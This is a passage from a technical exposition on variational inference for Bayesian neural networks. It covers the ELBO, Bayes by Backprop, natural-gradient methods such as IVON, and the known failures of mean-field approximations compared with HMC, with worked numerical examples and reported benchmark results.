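Variational inference (VI) replaces sampling with optimisation. We choose a family of simple distributions over the weights and look for the member closest to the posterior. The usual choice is the mean-field family, which gives each weight its own independent normal distribution N(μ, σ²). An optimiser can fit these means and variances on mini-batches, much as it trains an ordinary network, so VI avoids the millions of full passes through the data that HMC needs.

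### The evidence lower bound

Write q(w) for the approximation. VI measures its distance from the posterior by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(q ‖ posterior) = E_q[log q(w) − log p(w | D)],

where E_q is an average over weights drawn from q. The divergence is zero if the two distributions match and positive otherwise. We can't compute it directly, because p(w | D) contains the unknown p(D). But Bayes' rule gives log p(w | D) = log p(D | w) + log p(w) − log p(D), and substituting this leads to

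log p(D) = E_q[log p(D | w)] − KL(q ‖ prior) + KL(q ‖ posterior).

The first two terms on the right make up the evidence lower bound (ELBO):

ELBO = E_q[log p(D | w)] − KL(q ‖ prior).

Since log p(D) doesn't depend on q, any change to q that raises the ELBO lowers the divergence from the posterior by the same amount. ELBO stands for "evidence lower bound", because statisticians call p(D) the evidence and the ELBO can never exceed log p(D).

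We can check this in the one-weight model with observations 0, 0, 2 and 2 and a standard normal prior, where log p(D) is −6.88. For q = N(0.8, 0.2), the log-likelihood averaged over q is −6.16 and the divergence of q from the prior is 0.72, so the ELBO is also −6.88. The bound is exact because this q is the true posterior. If we keep the mean but cut the standard deviation from 0.45 to 0.1, the ELBO falls to −7.90, which is below log p(D) by 1.02, the divergence of the new q from the posterior.

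We can use the ELBO to rank two approximations, but not to measure how close either one is to the posterior, because we don't know log p(D) for a real network.

### The divergence from a Gaussian prior

With a Gaussian weight prior, half of the ELBO needs no sampling. For one weight with q = N(μ, σ²) and prior N(0, s²), the two averages are

E_q[log q] = −log σ − 1/2 − (1/2) log 2π,
E_q[log p] = −log s − (σ² + μ²)/(2s²) − (1/2) log 2π,

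and their difference is

KL = log(s/σ) + (σ² + μ²)/(2s²) − 1/2.

The weights are independent in both q and the prior, so the total is the sum over weights.

The μ term, μ²/(2s²), is the weight decay penalty again. The σ terms have no counterpart in ordinary training. Their sum is smallest at σ = s and grows without limit as σ shrinks to zero. Once σ is well below s, each further tenfold reduction adds about 2.3 to the sum, so it raises the ELBO only if it improves the average log-likelihood by more than that. A weight with no effect on the network's outputs returns exactly to the prior, with μ = 0 and σ = s.

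### One training step of Bayes by Backprop

The other term of the ELBO, the average log-likelihood, has no closed form in a network. We can estimate it by drawing weights from q, but training also requires its gradient with respect to μ and σ, and it isn't obvious how to differentiate through a random draw.

*Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell and colleagues, 2015) solved this with Bayes by Backprop, now the standard method, building on work by Hinton and van Camp (1993) and Graves (2011). Bayes by Backprop uses the reparameterisation trick, which draws ε from a standard normal distribution and sets w = μ + σε. All the randomness is now in ε, which doesn't depend on μ or σ, so the chain rule applies. The weight w changes by 1 per unit of μ and by ε per unit of σ.

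With a Gaussian prior and the closed-form divergence, one step that minimises the negative ELBO goes like this:

1. Draw a fresh ε for every weight and set w = μ + σε.
2. Run the data through the network with the weights w, and backpropagate as usual to get g, the gradient of minus the log-likelihood with respect to w.
3. Compute the gradient for μ, which is g + μ/s², and the gradient for σ, which is gε + σ/s² − 1/σ.
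4. Move μ and σ a small step against their gradients.

To keep σ positive, the algorithm stores ρ, where σ = log(1 + e^ρ), and multiplies the gradient for σ by 1/(1 + e^(−ρ)) to get the gradient for ρ. If a pass through the data has M mini-batches, each step includes 1/M of the divergence terms. Blundell and colleagues found that an uneven split also worked well, with about half the divergence on the first batch, a quarter on the second and so on.

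In the one-weight model, suppose training starts from μ = 0 and σ = 0.5, with a learning rate of 0.05. If the draw is ε = 1, then w = 0.5 and g = 4(w − 1) = −2. The gradient is −2 for μ and −2 + 0.5 − 2 = −3.5 for σ, so the step raises μ to 0.1 and σ to 0.53. If the draw is ε = −1, then w = −0.5 and g = −6. The gradient for σ is +4.5, and the step raises μ to 0.3 and lowers σ to 0.47.

The two draws move σ in opposite directions. The exact gradient for σ is 0.5, which happens to be the average of these two estimates.

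Blundell and colleagues preferred a different prior, a mixture of a broad and a narrow normal distribution, both centred on zero. Valdenegro-Toro gives their default standard deviations as 1.5 and 0.1. The divergence from this prior has no easy closed form, so Blundell and colleagues estimated it from the same draw of the weights. They found that using a closed form where one existed made no difference to performance.

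### Twice the parameters, and why not more

Bayes by Backprop stores two numbers per weight instead of one, so ResNet-50, an image classifier with 25.6 million weights, would have 51.2 million parameters. An optimiser that keeps running averages for every parameter would also have to keep twice as many. The extra storage is inconvenient but manageable.

Dropping the assumption that the weights are independent would greatly increase the memory and computation needed. For ResNet-50, a normal distribution that captures how every pair of weights varies together needs a covariance matrix with 25.6 million rows and columns. The matrix is symmetric, so only about half of its 6.6 × 10¹⁴ entries need to be stored. *Large-scale empirical tuning and comparison of default optimizers for variational inference* (Campbell, Huggins and colleagues, 2026) gives the total as d²/2 + 3d/2 numbers for d weights,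 including the means, which comes to 1.3 petabytes at four bytes per number. The gradient would need the same amount of memory again, and each draw of the weights would require about 3 × 10¹⁴ multiplications before the network processed an image.

So at this size almost everyone assumes independence, or something close to it, which has consequences for the width of the resulting intervals.

### Noisy gradients and slow convergence

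Ordinary training has one source of randomness, the choice of mini-batch. VI adds a second, the draw of ε. In the example above, the gradient for σ has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 4.9 across draws, even with all four observations in every step. Averaging about a hundred draws would reduce the noise to the size of the mean gradient. At the optimum, the standard deviation is still 2.7. The noise is harder to average away in a network, because each draw perturbs every weight and each weight's gradient reflects the perturbations of all the others.

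Averaging several draws per step reduces the noise, but each draw needs its own forward and backward pass. The alternative is to use one draw per step and take more, smaller steps.

Convergence can be slow even without noise. Khan (2025), in *Information Geometry of Variational Bayes*, uses linear regression to explain why. Newton's method, which divides the gradient by the curvature, solves a linear regression in one step. Gradient descent may need many steps for the same problem, depending on how unequal the curvature is in different directions. VI has a similar structure, except that the relevant matrix measures how much q changes when its parameters change. Plain gradient descent on μ and σ does not account for this, even though moving μ by 0.1 hardly alters a normal distribution with σ = 1 but shifts one with σ = 0.01 by ten standard deviations.

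The step size therefore needs tuning, and no single setting works for every problem. Campbell and colleagues ran 56 optimisation algorithms on 1,092 problems with nine step sizes each, for a total of more than 550,000 runs. Three quarters of the problems were VI, and the rest were MAP estimation. Adam, a widely used optimiser for neural networks, was perhaps the best single default with a step size of 10⁻⁴, but it came first on only about 7% of the problems and in the top ten on about 35%. Most of the algorithms failed on more than 20% of at least one type of problem.

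Running five chosen optimisers in parallel and keeping the best result nearly always came close to the best performance of all 56. This is practical for the study's posteriors, which had at most about 10,000 dimensions, but much less attractive when one training run takes days.

### What a step takes on a GPU

Kim (2026), in *Large-scale Score-based Variational Posterior Inference for Bayesian Deep Neural Networks*, timed VI on an Nvidia V100, a data-centre GPU, with batches of 16 pet photographs. The networks were ResNet-101, with about 43 million weights, and ViT-L-32, a vision transformer with about 305 million. Standard VI here means maximising the ELBO with the reparameterisation trick.

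| Method | ResNet-101, time per step | ResNet-101, memory | ViT-L-32, time per step | ViT-L-32, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.13 s | 0.30 GB | 0.20 s | 2.09 GB |
| Standard VI | 0.25 s | 0.96 GB | 0.30 s | 6.85 GB |
| Score-based VI | 0.33 s | 0.33 GB | 0.43 s | 2.30 GB |

Standard VI took about twice as long per step as ordinary training on the ResNet and one and a half times as long on the transformer. Memory use more than tripled on both, a larger increase than expected from doubling the parameters alone. These per-step figures exclude tuning and any extra steps that noisy gradients make necessary.

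The last row is Kim's own method, score-based VI, which adjusts q until its score matches the posterior's. The score of a distribution is the gradient of its log density with respect to the weights. For the posterior, this is the same gradient that HMC uses, so computing it doesn't require p(D).

Each round draws weights from the current approximation, qₜ, and estimates the posterior's score at those weights from a mini-batch. The method then fits a new q by minimising

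α ‖score of q − score of qₜ‖² + ‖score of q − estimated posterior score‖²,

averaged over the draws. The first term keeps the new q near the old one, and α rises from 0 towards 1 over the run. Because the draws come from qₜ, which stays fixed during the round, the algorithm doesn't have to differentiate through them. Kim credits this with some of the method's efficiency, and its memory use is only about 10% above that of ordinary training.

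In the one-weight model, the posterior's score is −5(w − 0.8). Starting from N(0, 0.25), whose score is −4w, a round with α = 0.5 and no noise gives a new score equal to one third of the old score plus two thirds of the posterior's. This is the score of a normal distribution with mean 0.57 and variance 0.21, which is most of the way to the posterior, N(0.8, 0.2). Kim proves that the rounds converge to the posterior if the family is rich enough and each round solves its problem exactly, but acknowledges that both conditions may fail in practice.

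Score-based VI had a lower calibration error and a slightly lower error rate than standard VI in all eight combinations of four image datasets and two networks. Its timings are hard to interpret, though. The training details specify one draw per step, but in a separate timing test on the same transformer, the reported times were 0.43 seconds for five draws and 0.10 for one. A time of 0.10 seconds would be half that of ordinary training, which is implausible for a method that does at least as much work.

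The other problem is that the method may be fitting a distribution much narrower than the Bayesian posterior. Kim divides the training loss by a temperature of 10⁻⁶, which multiplies its weight relative to the prior by a million. If this is the usual average loss per image, the correct multiplier under Bayes' rule is the number of training images, which is a few thousand at most. The credible intervals would then be too narrow, even if the average predictions score well.

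### Natural gradients

If plain gradients are slow because they ignore how much q changes, one remedy is to measure each step by that change. The result is the natural gradient. For a mean-field Gaussian with mean m and precision (one over the variance) P for each weight, Khan shows that the update takes a simple form:

P ← (1 − r) P + r × (average curvature of the loss)
m ← m − r × (average gradient of the loss) / P

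Here r is the learning rate, the loss is the negative log of the product of the likelihood and the prior, and both averages are over weights drawn from q. The precision becomes a running average of the curvature, and the mean takes a Newton-like step.

In the one-weight model, the loss has curvature 5 everywhere. From any starting mean and variance, one step with r = 1 gives the exact posterior, with precision 5 and mean 0.8. Khan proves that one step also gives the exact posterior in every model whose prior, likelihood and posterior share a suitable form. In a network, the curvature varies with the weights, so training takes many steps, but the method adapts the step size to each weight.

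The difficulty is estimating the curvature. In 2019 Osawa and colleagues used variational online Gauss–Newton (VOGN) to do this and obtained promising results on ImageNet. VOGN squares the gradient of each training example separately and then averages the squares. Deep-learning software normally returns only the average gradient of a batch, and squaring that average gives a different result. If two examples have gradients of +1 and −1, for instance, the average of the squares is 1, but the square of the average is 0. Computing every example's gradient separately made VOGN require about twice as much computation as Adam.

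The shortcut of squaring the batch gradient performs much worse than VOGN's estimate. *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (Shen, Daheim and colleagues, 2024) tested both with ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. The shortcut gave 88.8% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.070, compared with 92.4% and 0.008 for VOGN's estimate.

### IVON, step by step

Shen and colleagues instead estimated curvature from the random draw that VI makes anyway. Their optimiser, Improved Variational Online Newton (IVON), adapts a 2020 method by Lin and colleagues. Let ℓ(w) be minus the log-likelihood divided by the number of training examples N, and let δ = 1/(Ns²), which acts as the weight decay setting. For each weight, IVON stores a mean m, a running average of gradients g and a running average of curvature h. One step consists of the following updates:

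1. Draw w = m + σε and compute ĝ, the mini-batch gradient of ℓ at w.
2. Estimate the curvature: ĥ = ĝ (w − m)/σ².
3. Update the average gradient: g ← β₁g + (1 − β₁)ĝ.
4. Update the average curvature: h ← β₂h + (1 − β₂)ĥ + ½(1 − β₂)²(h − ĥ)²/(h + δ).
5. Move the mean: m ← m − α(g + δm)/(h + δ), where α is the learning rate and g has a small correction for its start at zero.
6. Read off the variance: σ² = 1/(N(h + δ)).

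The second step works because curvature is the rate at which the slope changes. If the slope tends to increase with w, the product ĝ(w − m) is positive on average. When q is normal, the average of ĥ over draws equals the average curvature.

A single estimate can still be far off. In the one-weight model, ℓ has gradient w − 1 and curvature 1. With m = 0 and σ = 0.5, the draw ε = 1 gives ĥ = −1 and ε = −1 gives ĥ = 3. These average to the correct curvature of 1, but the first, used alone, would imply a negative variance. To avoid this, IVON sets β₂ very close to one, typically 0.99999, so that h averages over roughly 100,000 steps. The last term of step 4 also keeps h + δ positive, because it prevents h + δ from falling below half its previous value in one step.

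Once h reaches 1, step 6 gives σ² = 1/(4 × (1 + 0.25)) = 0.2, the exact posterior variance.

Like Adam, IVON stores three numbers per weight. Adam stores the weight, a running average of its gradient and a running average of its squared gradient. IVON stores the mean instead of the weight and the curvature instead of the squared gradient. It computes the variance from the curvature with a simple formula, so it needs no extra memory for the second set of parameters that Bayes by Backprop trains. Each training step still takes one forward and one backward pass.

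Shen and colleagues trained ResNet-20 in 0.38 hours with either Adam or IVON, and in 0.68 hours with VOGN. For language models, IVON was slower than Adam. It took 18.5 hours instead of 15.0 (23% longer) to train the smallest GPT-2, and 44.7 instead of 37.5 (19% longer) to train the middle size. It also used 6% and 17% more memory, respectively. Shen and colleagues suggest the extra sampling step and unoptimised code as possible reasons.

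### What the 2024 tests showed

Shen and colleagues were the first to train a large language model from scratch with VI. They trained three sizes of GPT-2 on about 49 billion tokens of web text. The largest had 773 million weights and reached a perplexity of 12.6, against 13.0 with AdamW, the version of Adam most common in language modelling. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that would match the model's uncertainty, so lower is better. For the two smaller models, perplexity was 0.2 and 0.4 lower with VI than with AdamW. These networks are tiny next to the language models of 2026, but they showed that VI can train a transformer.

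On ImageNet, ResNet-50 reached 77.5% accuracy with IVON and 75.2% with AdamW, with calibration errors of 0.022 and 0.066 respectively. However, AdamW is a weak baseline for this task. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, the traditional choice for such networks, reached 76.6% accuracy with a calibration error of 0.038, so IVON's advantage over it is smaller.

The 77.5% accuracy and 0.022 calibration error also come from averaging the predictions of 64 networks drawn from q. With the mean weights alone, IVON scored 77.3% and 0.035. Averaging therefore adds little accuracy but accounts for most of the improvement in calibration over SGD. It takes 64 forward passes per prediction instead of one.

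Bayes by Backprop does worse than IVON under similar conditions. With ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and 64 samples for each method, Bayes by Backprop had 91.1% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.053, while IVON had 92.7% and 0.008. Both fit the same kind of distribution, so the difference comes largely from how well each optimiser fits it.

An earlier version of IVON won a 2021 competition that compared methods' predictions with those from a reference posterior computed on hundreds of TPUs. The winning entry combined five separately trained IVON models, so it was more than a single mean-field approximation.

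### Language and audio models in 2025 and 2026

People usually adapt an existing large language model rather than train one from scratch. A common method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each large weight matrix and adds a trainable correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. Only the entries of A and B need a posterior, so there are far fewer parameters to infer.

Cong, Daheim and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning*, used IVON to adapt Llama-3.2-3B, a language model with about three billion weights, to six sets of commonsense questions. They compared IVON with AdamW and with BLoB, a version of Bayes by Backprop for LoRA that treats only A as uncertain. The figures are averages in percent, and the last two columns use predictions averaged over 10 draws.

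| Method | Accuracy, mean weights | ECE, mean weights | Accuracy, 10 draws | ECE, 10 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 79.5 | 18.7 | – | – |
| BLoB | 80.1 | 10.9 | 78.4 | 5.4 |
| IVON | 80.8 | 13.3 | 80.7 | 10.1 |

BLoB is the better calibrated of the two, but with sampling its accuracy is more than a point lower than AdamW's. IVON keeps its accuracy but still has a calibration error of 10 points. Part of its gain comes from an extra step after training, in which Cong and colleagues set to zero the 10% of LoRA weights with the largest variances. This visibly improved calibration. IVON also raised the accuracy of another three-billion-weight model, Qwen-2.5-3B, from 66.9% to 68.7% on school mathematics problems. Results on a test of Python code generation were mixed.

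In *Improving Audio Question Answering with Variational Inference*, Chen (2026) used IVON with LoRA to train Qwen2.5-Omni 3B to answer questions about recordings of marine mammals and everyday sounds. Accuracy was 80.97%, close to the 80.45% reached with AdamW, but calibration error fell from 15.7 with AdamW to 11.2 with IVON's mean weights and 9.5 with eight draws of the weights. Chen puts the extra training overhead at about 1%.

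The IVON model's better confidence scores let it answer more questions than the AdamW model when both could decline to answer. With a 5% error rate allowed on answered questions, the IVON model could answer 58.4% of all questions and the AdamW model 41.8%.

Chen's settings, however, produce a distribution far from the posterior defined by Bayes' rule. IVON lets the user replace N in the variance formula with an "effective sample size". Chen set this to 10 million for a training set of about 8,000 questions, which makes every standard deviation about 35 times smaller for the same curvature. Chen also set weight decay to zero, so no Gaussian prior held the weights near zero. The large effective sample size keeps training stable on small data sets, and the calibration results are real, but a 95% interval from these draws would not be a 95% credible interval under the stated model.

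### The costs that remain

IVON has removed most of the extra training time per step and, compared with Adam, most of the extra memory, but it still needs tuning. Its results depend heavily on h₀, the starting value of the curvature. On CIFAR-10, Shen and colleagues got 92.7% accuracy from ResNet-20 with h₀ = 0.5, 86.7% with 0.01 and 9.9%, no better than guessing, with 0.001. By the formula for the variance, with 50,000 training images and their weight decay setting, the first steps add noise with a standard deviation of 0.006 to each weight when h₀ = 0.5, but 0.13 when h₀ = 0.001, which is too much for the network to learn. They did use 0.001 for GPT-2, where the training set is vastly larger.

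Setting IVON's β₂ to 0.999, a typical value for Adam, can make training unstable. IVON also works poorly with batch normalisation, a standard component of image networks that rescales activations using statistics from each batch, so the ImageNet network used a different kind of normalisation.

Averaging over several draws of the weights in each training step improves the results, but each draw requires another forward and backward pass. Shen and colleagues doubt that there is an easy way to avoid this extra computation.

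Prediction has changed least. A trained mean-field posterior takes little storage. For ResNet-50, the means and variances take about 205 megabytes and can generate any number of networks, whereas a sampling method has to store every network it keeps. But each network drawn from the posterior needs its own forward pass, and averaging only a few can give worse predictions than using the mean weights alone. In Chen's tests, four or fewer draws sometimes lowered accuracy in this way, and GPT-2 needed more than eight before averaging improved its perplexity. Credible intervals need many more draws than average predictions do.

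## What does variational inference get wrong about uncertainty?

The mean-field approximation treats the weights as independent, but training data usually make them correlated in the posterior. Take the model y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + noise, with no hidden layer. Suppose each weight has a prior variance of 1.9, the noise variance is 1, and all five observations are at the input (1, −1). The output there is w₁ − w₂, so the data narrow down the difference between the weights but give no information about their sum. In the posterior, each weight has a variance of almost exactly 1 and the correlation between them is about 0.9.

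Let v₁ and v₂ be the variances in the mean-field approximation. Once its means match the posterior's, its KL divergence from the posterior is

½ (Λ₁₁v₁ + Λ₂₂v₂ − log v₁ − log v₂) + constant,

where Λ is the inverse of the posterior covariance matrix. For unit variances and a correlation of 0.9, Λ₁₁ and Λ₂₂ both equal 1/(1 − 0.9²) = 5.26. The divergence is smallest when each v is 1/5.26 = 0.19. This is the variance that one weight would have if we knew the other exactly.

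| Quantity | True variance | Mean-field variance | True 95% interval | Mean-field 95% interval | Posterior probability inside the mean-field interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One weight | 1 | 0.19 | ±1.96 | ±0.85 | 61% |
| Sum, the output at (1, 1) | 3.8 | 0.38 | ±3.82 | ±1.21 | 46% |
| Difference, the output at (1, −1) | 0.2 | 0.38 | ±0.88 | ±1.21 | 99% |

At (1, 1), where the data provide no information, the variance should stay at its prior value of 3.8, but VI cuts it by a factor of ten and so is overconfident. At (1, −1), where all the data are, VI makes the interval too wide.

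VI produces small variances because it minimises KL(q ‖ posterior), which is an average over q. This heavily penalises q for putting probability where the posterior has almost none, but hardly penalises it for leaving out regions that the posterior includes. The best q therefore fits inside the narrow ridge of the posterior. No distribution with independent weights can match the posterior variances of the single weights, their sum and their difference all at once. Giving each weight its true variance of 1 would correct the intervals for single weights, but the sum and the difference would then both have variance 2 instead of 3.8 and 0.2.

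Lee, Deb and Mukherjee (2025), in *CLT in high-dimensional Bayesian linear regression with low SNR*, find the same pattern in regressions with many coefficients. The mean-field variance can be smaller than, equal to or larger than the posterior variance, depending on the design of the experiment and the combination of coefficients. They call the larger variance surprising because statisticians commonly expect VI to underestimate variance.

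### Too little uncertainty between clusters of data

Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, prove that independence also limits the intervals of networks with one hidden layer. Their theorem is about ReLU units, which output max(0, a) for an input a. Take two inputs p and q on a line through the origin, one on each side of it. At any point r between them that is closer to the origin than both,

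Var f(r) ≤ Var f(p) + Var f(q).

The same bound holds on lines that miss the origin if they cross, at a right angle, a plane where one input coordinate is zero.

Suppose plentiful data around p and q give the output a standard deviation of 0.1 at each point. The output's variance between them is then at most 0.02, so the 95% interval can widen only from ±0.20 to ±0.28, however far apart p and q are. A different prior or a better optimiser can't raise this limit, because it applies to every mean-field Gaussian.

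Most of the reason is visible in the formula for the variance. For fixed hidden-layer weights, the variance of the output is

Σ Var(wᵢ) max(0, aᵢ)² + Var(b),

where wᵢ is the output weight of hidden unit i, aᵢ is that unit's input and b is the output bias. Each aᵢ is a linear function of x, so each term is zero up to some point and then rises as a parabola. A sum of such curves can't have a hump between two low points. If the output weights were correlated, the formula would also have covariance terms. Negative ones could cancel the variance near the data and leave it large in between. Uncertainty about the hidden-layer weights adds another term, which can have a hump, but Foong and colleagues prove that the hump is too small to break the bound.

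To check that the exact posterior widens between clusters, they trained a network with 50 hidden units on two separate clusters of points. HMC and the infinite-width Gaussian process gave almost identical results, with much more uncertainty between the clusters than near the data. Mean-field VI was as confident between the clusters as near them, so its overconfidence came from the approximation, not the model.

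The missing uncertainty matters in active learning, where an algorithm chooses which data points to label next. Foong and colleagues tested this on a data set about ship engines with 14 inputs and 11,934 points. Each method started with five random points and then added 50 more, each time choosing the point with the highest predictive variance. The table gives the average error on held-out data, on a scale where always predicting zero scores about 1.

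| Hidden layers | Gaussian process, chosen points | Gaussian process, random points | Mean-field VI, chosen points | Mean-field VI, random points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.32 |

Compared with choosing points at random, choosing them by their uncertainty cut the error to about a third with exact inference, but made it six times as large with mean-field VI and one hidden layer. The data form clusters, and VI never picked a point from the clusters nearest the origin, which lie between the others. Extra layers reduced the problem, but even with four layers, the chosen points were no better than random ones.

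### Does depth solve the problem?

Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020) argue in *Liberty or Depth* that the mean-field assumption matters much less in deep networks. The important distribution is the one over functions, and a deep network can produce a complicated one even when its weights are independent.

Adding a layer can produce correlations that a single layer of independent weights cannot represent. For example, in a linear network with output c(ax₁ + bx₂), where a, b and c are independent, the effective weights on the two inputs are ca and cb, which are correlated because they share the factor c. If all three weights have mean 1, and the variance is 1 for c and 0.05 for a and b, the correlation is 1/1.1 ≈ 0.91.

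Farquhar and colleagues prove that a linear network with three or more layers of weights can have correlations between every pair of its effective weights. They also show that three layers can reproduce the matrix variate Gaussian, a popular structured approximation that models correlations explicitly but takes more computation. They extend part of this result to some nonlinear networks, in a small region around each input. Finally, they prove that a mean-field network with two sufficiently wide hidden layers can match the true distribution of the prediction at any input as closely as desired.

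Foong and colleagues prove a similar theorem, that a mean-field network with two hidden layers can approximate any continuous mean and variance functions. Both groups therefore agree that good mean-field approximations exist in deeper networks, but disagree about whether maximising the ELBO finds them.

Foong and colleagues tested this by comparing VI's standard deviations with those of the Gaussian process along the line between the two clusters of data. At every depth they tried, VI's were often about ten times too small in the gap and somewhat too large at the data. They then started the optimiser from a distribution that had the right uncertainty in the gap. Training removed that uncertainty, which suggests that the overconfident solution has a higher ELBO.

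Farquhar and colleagues fitted Gaussians to HMC samples from small networks and found that ignoring correlations lost less information as depth increased. In large image classifiers, they found no significant difference in performance between an approximation with correlations and one without. Neither result shows how wide the intervals are in a gap in the data. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, a 2022 response to Foong and colleagues, includes an experiment with such a gap. A mean-field network with three hidden layers of 100 units showed substantial uncertainty there, though less than HMC. But the experiment used temperatures from 0.1 to 100 to balance the prior against the data, which changes the objective. The result therefore doesn't show that optimizing the standard ELBO gives good intervals.

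### Wide networks that ignore the data

Making a network too wide can cause the opposite error, where intervals stay as wide as the prior's even at the data. In *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*, Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022) study regression with normal noise, using networks with odd activation functions (φ(−a) = −φ(a)), such as tanh. They prove that as such a network grows wider, the predictions of the best mean-field approximation converge to those of the prior. The true posterior instead converges to the posterior of a Gaussian process, which does fit the data.

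With M hidden units, standard normal priors and no output bias, the average output of a network with one hidden layer is

(1/√M) Σ E[wᵢ] E[tanh(aᵢ)].

Because q treats wᵢ and aᵢ as independent, the average of their product is the product of their averages. Both averages are zero under the prior. To move the output away from zero, VI has to shift the means of both the output weights and the hidden-layer weights. Each shift of size μ adds μ²/2 to the divergence from the prior.

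That divergence has a ceiling that doesn't depend on M. The best q must have an ELBO at least as high as the prior's, so its divergence can't exceed the improvement in the average log-likelihood, and a fixed data set allows only so much improvement. In a wide network, the permitted shifts have almost no effect on the output. For one input variable, Coker and colleagues prove that

|average output at x| ≤ (2/3) √((1 + x²)/M) × KL(q ‖ prior).

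If the divergence is 10, the average output at x = 1 can be at most 0.30 with 1,000 hidden units and 0.03 with 100,000.

The true posterior avoids this limit because its weights are dependent. In the earlier tanh example with two peaks, each weight has a mean of zero, but the average output is positive because the two weights always share a sign.

The theorem holds at any depth, so it also limits the argument that depth restores flexibility. A good approximation may exist in a wide tanh network, but it has a lower ELBO than one that ignores the data. Coker and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are too loose to apply to networks of ordinary size, but in practice the problem can start at much smaller widths than the bounds require. When they trained networks on two observations, −1 and +1, the average output was within about 0.01 of zero once the networks had more than 1,000 hidden units.

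The theorem doesn't apply to ReLU networks because the average of a ReLU unit isn't zero under the prior. Raising the mean of every output weight by 1/√M adds only M × 1/(2M) = 1/2 to the divergence, but it shifts the output by an amount that doesn't shrink with width. Coker and colleagues use this to construct a data set that wide ReLU networks fit. On all the data sets in their comparison, however, their ReLU networks fit worse as width increased.

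### Noise from unused weights

Networks of ordinary size often underfit with mean-field VI too. Tomczak, Swaroop and colleagues, in *Collapsed Variational Bounds for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021), trace much of this to hidden units that the network doesn't need. Maximizing the ELBO pulls the weights into such a unit back to the prior, where they vary widely between samples. Some of that variation passes through the activation function to the output as noise. They found that deleting these weights after training can improve the predictions.

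Their remedy is to learn the centre of each weight's prior instead of fixing it at zero. Each weight has a prior N(m, s²), and its centre m has a prior N(0, t²). The best distribution for m has a closed form, so they substitute it into the objective and never have to train it, which gives the "collapsed" bound. For a weight with q = N(μ, σ²), the penalty becomes

(σ² + aμ²)/(2s²) − log σ − ½ log a + constant, with a = s²/(s² + t²).

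Setting a = 1 gives the standard penalty. Tomczak and colleagues recommend a = 0.05, which weakens the pull of the means toward zero by a factor of 20 and leaves the σ terms unchanged. An unused unit can then have a bias so negative that its ReLU outputs zero whatever values the other weights take, so the unit no longer passes on noise.

On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, networks with two hidden layers of 400 units had an error rate of 2.42% with standard mean-field VI and 1.34% with the collapsed bound. With 800 units per layer, the error rates were 2.58% and 1.42%. The collapsed bound also gave better test likelihoods on all eight regression data sets in the study, and it prevented the severe loss of performance that occurred with the standard method in deeper networks.

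However, better predictions don't necessarily mean a better approximation to the posterior. A normal prior with a normally distributed centre is equivalent to the wider prior N(0, s² + t²). The ordinary ELBO for that wider prior has the same penalty on μ as the collapsed bound, but it gives unused weights a variance of s² + t², whereas the collapsed bound gives them s². Simple algebra shows that the collapsed bound lies further below log p(D) than this ELBO does. It is tighter only than a bound that fits the prior centres less well. The better predictions therefore seem to come from a penalty that suits networks better, not from a closer match to the posterior.

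Nor is underfitting inevitable with a fixed prior centred on zero, as IVON's accuracy on ImageNet shows.

### A test where HMC had the narrower intervals

All these objections treat HMC or a Gaussian process as the standard. But Sheinkman and Wade (2025) found that mean-field VI had better intervals than HMC in most of their experiments. Their paper, *The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks*, was later published as *Understanding the Trade-Offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification*.

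They trained on 500 noisy observations of the function sin(10x)x², with x between 0 and 2, and tested on 100 more. They used networks with one hidden layer of 20, 200, 1,000 or 2,000 units and either ReLU or sigmoid activations. They ran HMC with the No-U-Turn Sampler and kept 1,000 samples for the smallest network and 2,000 for the others.

HMC was more accurate than VI at every width and with both activations. But its 95% credible intervals for the function were much too narrow, and they missed the true curve more often than VI's did. Sheinkman and Wade judged that VI with ReLU units offered the best balance of accuracy, uncertainty and computing time, especially in wide networks. Fitting one 20-unit ReLU network with HMC took as long as 35 VI runs.

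With sigmoid units at widths of 1,000 and 2,000, variational inference's predictions returned to the prior and missed the data entirely. Coker and colleagues predicted this failure, since a sigmoid is an odd function plus a constant.

In a second experiment, Sheinkman and Wade varied the depth from one to six hidden layers of 20 units each. VI with ReLU units generally improved in accuracy and coverage with more layers, which supports Farquhar and colleagues. VI with sigmoid units followed the same pattern except for a sharp drop at five layers. Adding layers made HMC worse with ReLU units and no better with sigmoid units. Its running time grew more than 15-fold with ReLU and more than 30-fold with sigmoid.

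They also tested extrapolation by training on the 370 observations in the middle of the input range and testing on the 130 outside it. HMC with ReLU units still had a low error, but its intervals contained the truth at almost none of the test points. VI's intervals contained it more often, but not because they widened away from the training data, as they should. With 200 ReLU units, neither method became noticeably less certain there.

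Sheinkman and Wade suggest that HMC's intervals may have been too narrow because the chain mixed poorly and missed parts of the posterior. This is plausible, but one of their results counts against the simplest version of this explanation. If each chain had been stuck near a different group of functions, combining chains should have produced much wider intervals. They combined ten HMC runs, each from a random starting point, on the 20-unit ReLU network, and the resulting intervals were hardly any better than those of a single run.

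Their prior for the noise may also have made the intervals too narrow. They drew the noise level from the positive half of N(0, 0.001), while the true noise was N(0, 0.25). If the second number is a standard deviation in both cases, as it appears to be in their weight priors, the prior makes the true noise level extremely unlikely. A rough calculation gives a fitted noise level near 0.07 instead of 0.25. The model would then treat each observation as far more precise than it was, and even perfect sampling would give intervals about a third of the correct width.

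VI used the same prior, so the prior doesn't explain why VI's intervals were wider. The extra noise from unused weights might explain it. If so, VI's better coverage comes partly from two errors that offset each other, and it might not carry over to a model with a sensible noise prior.

### Intervals for new observations

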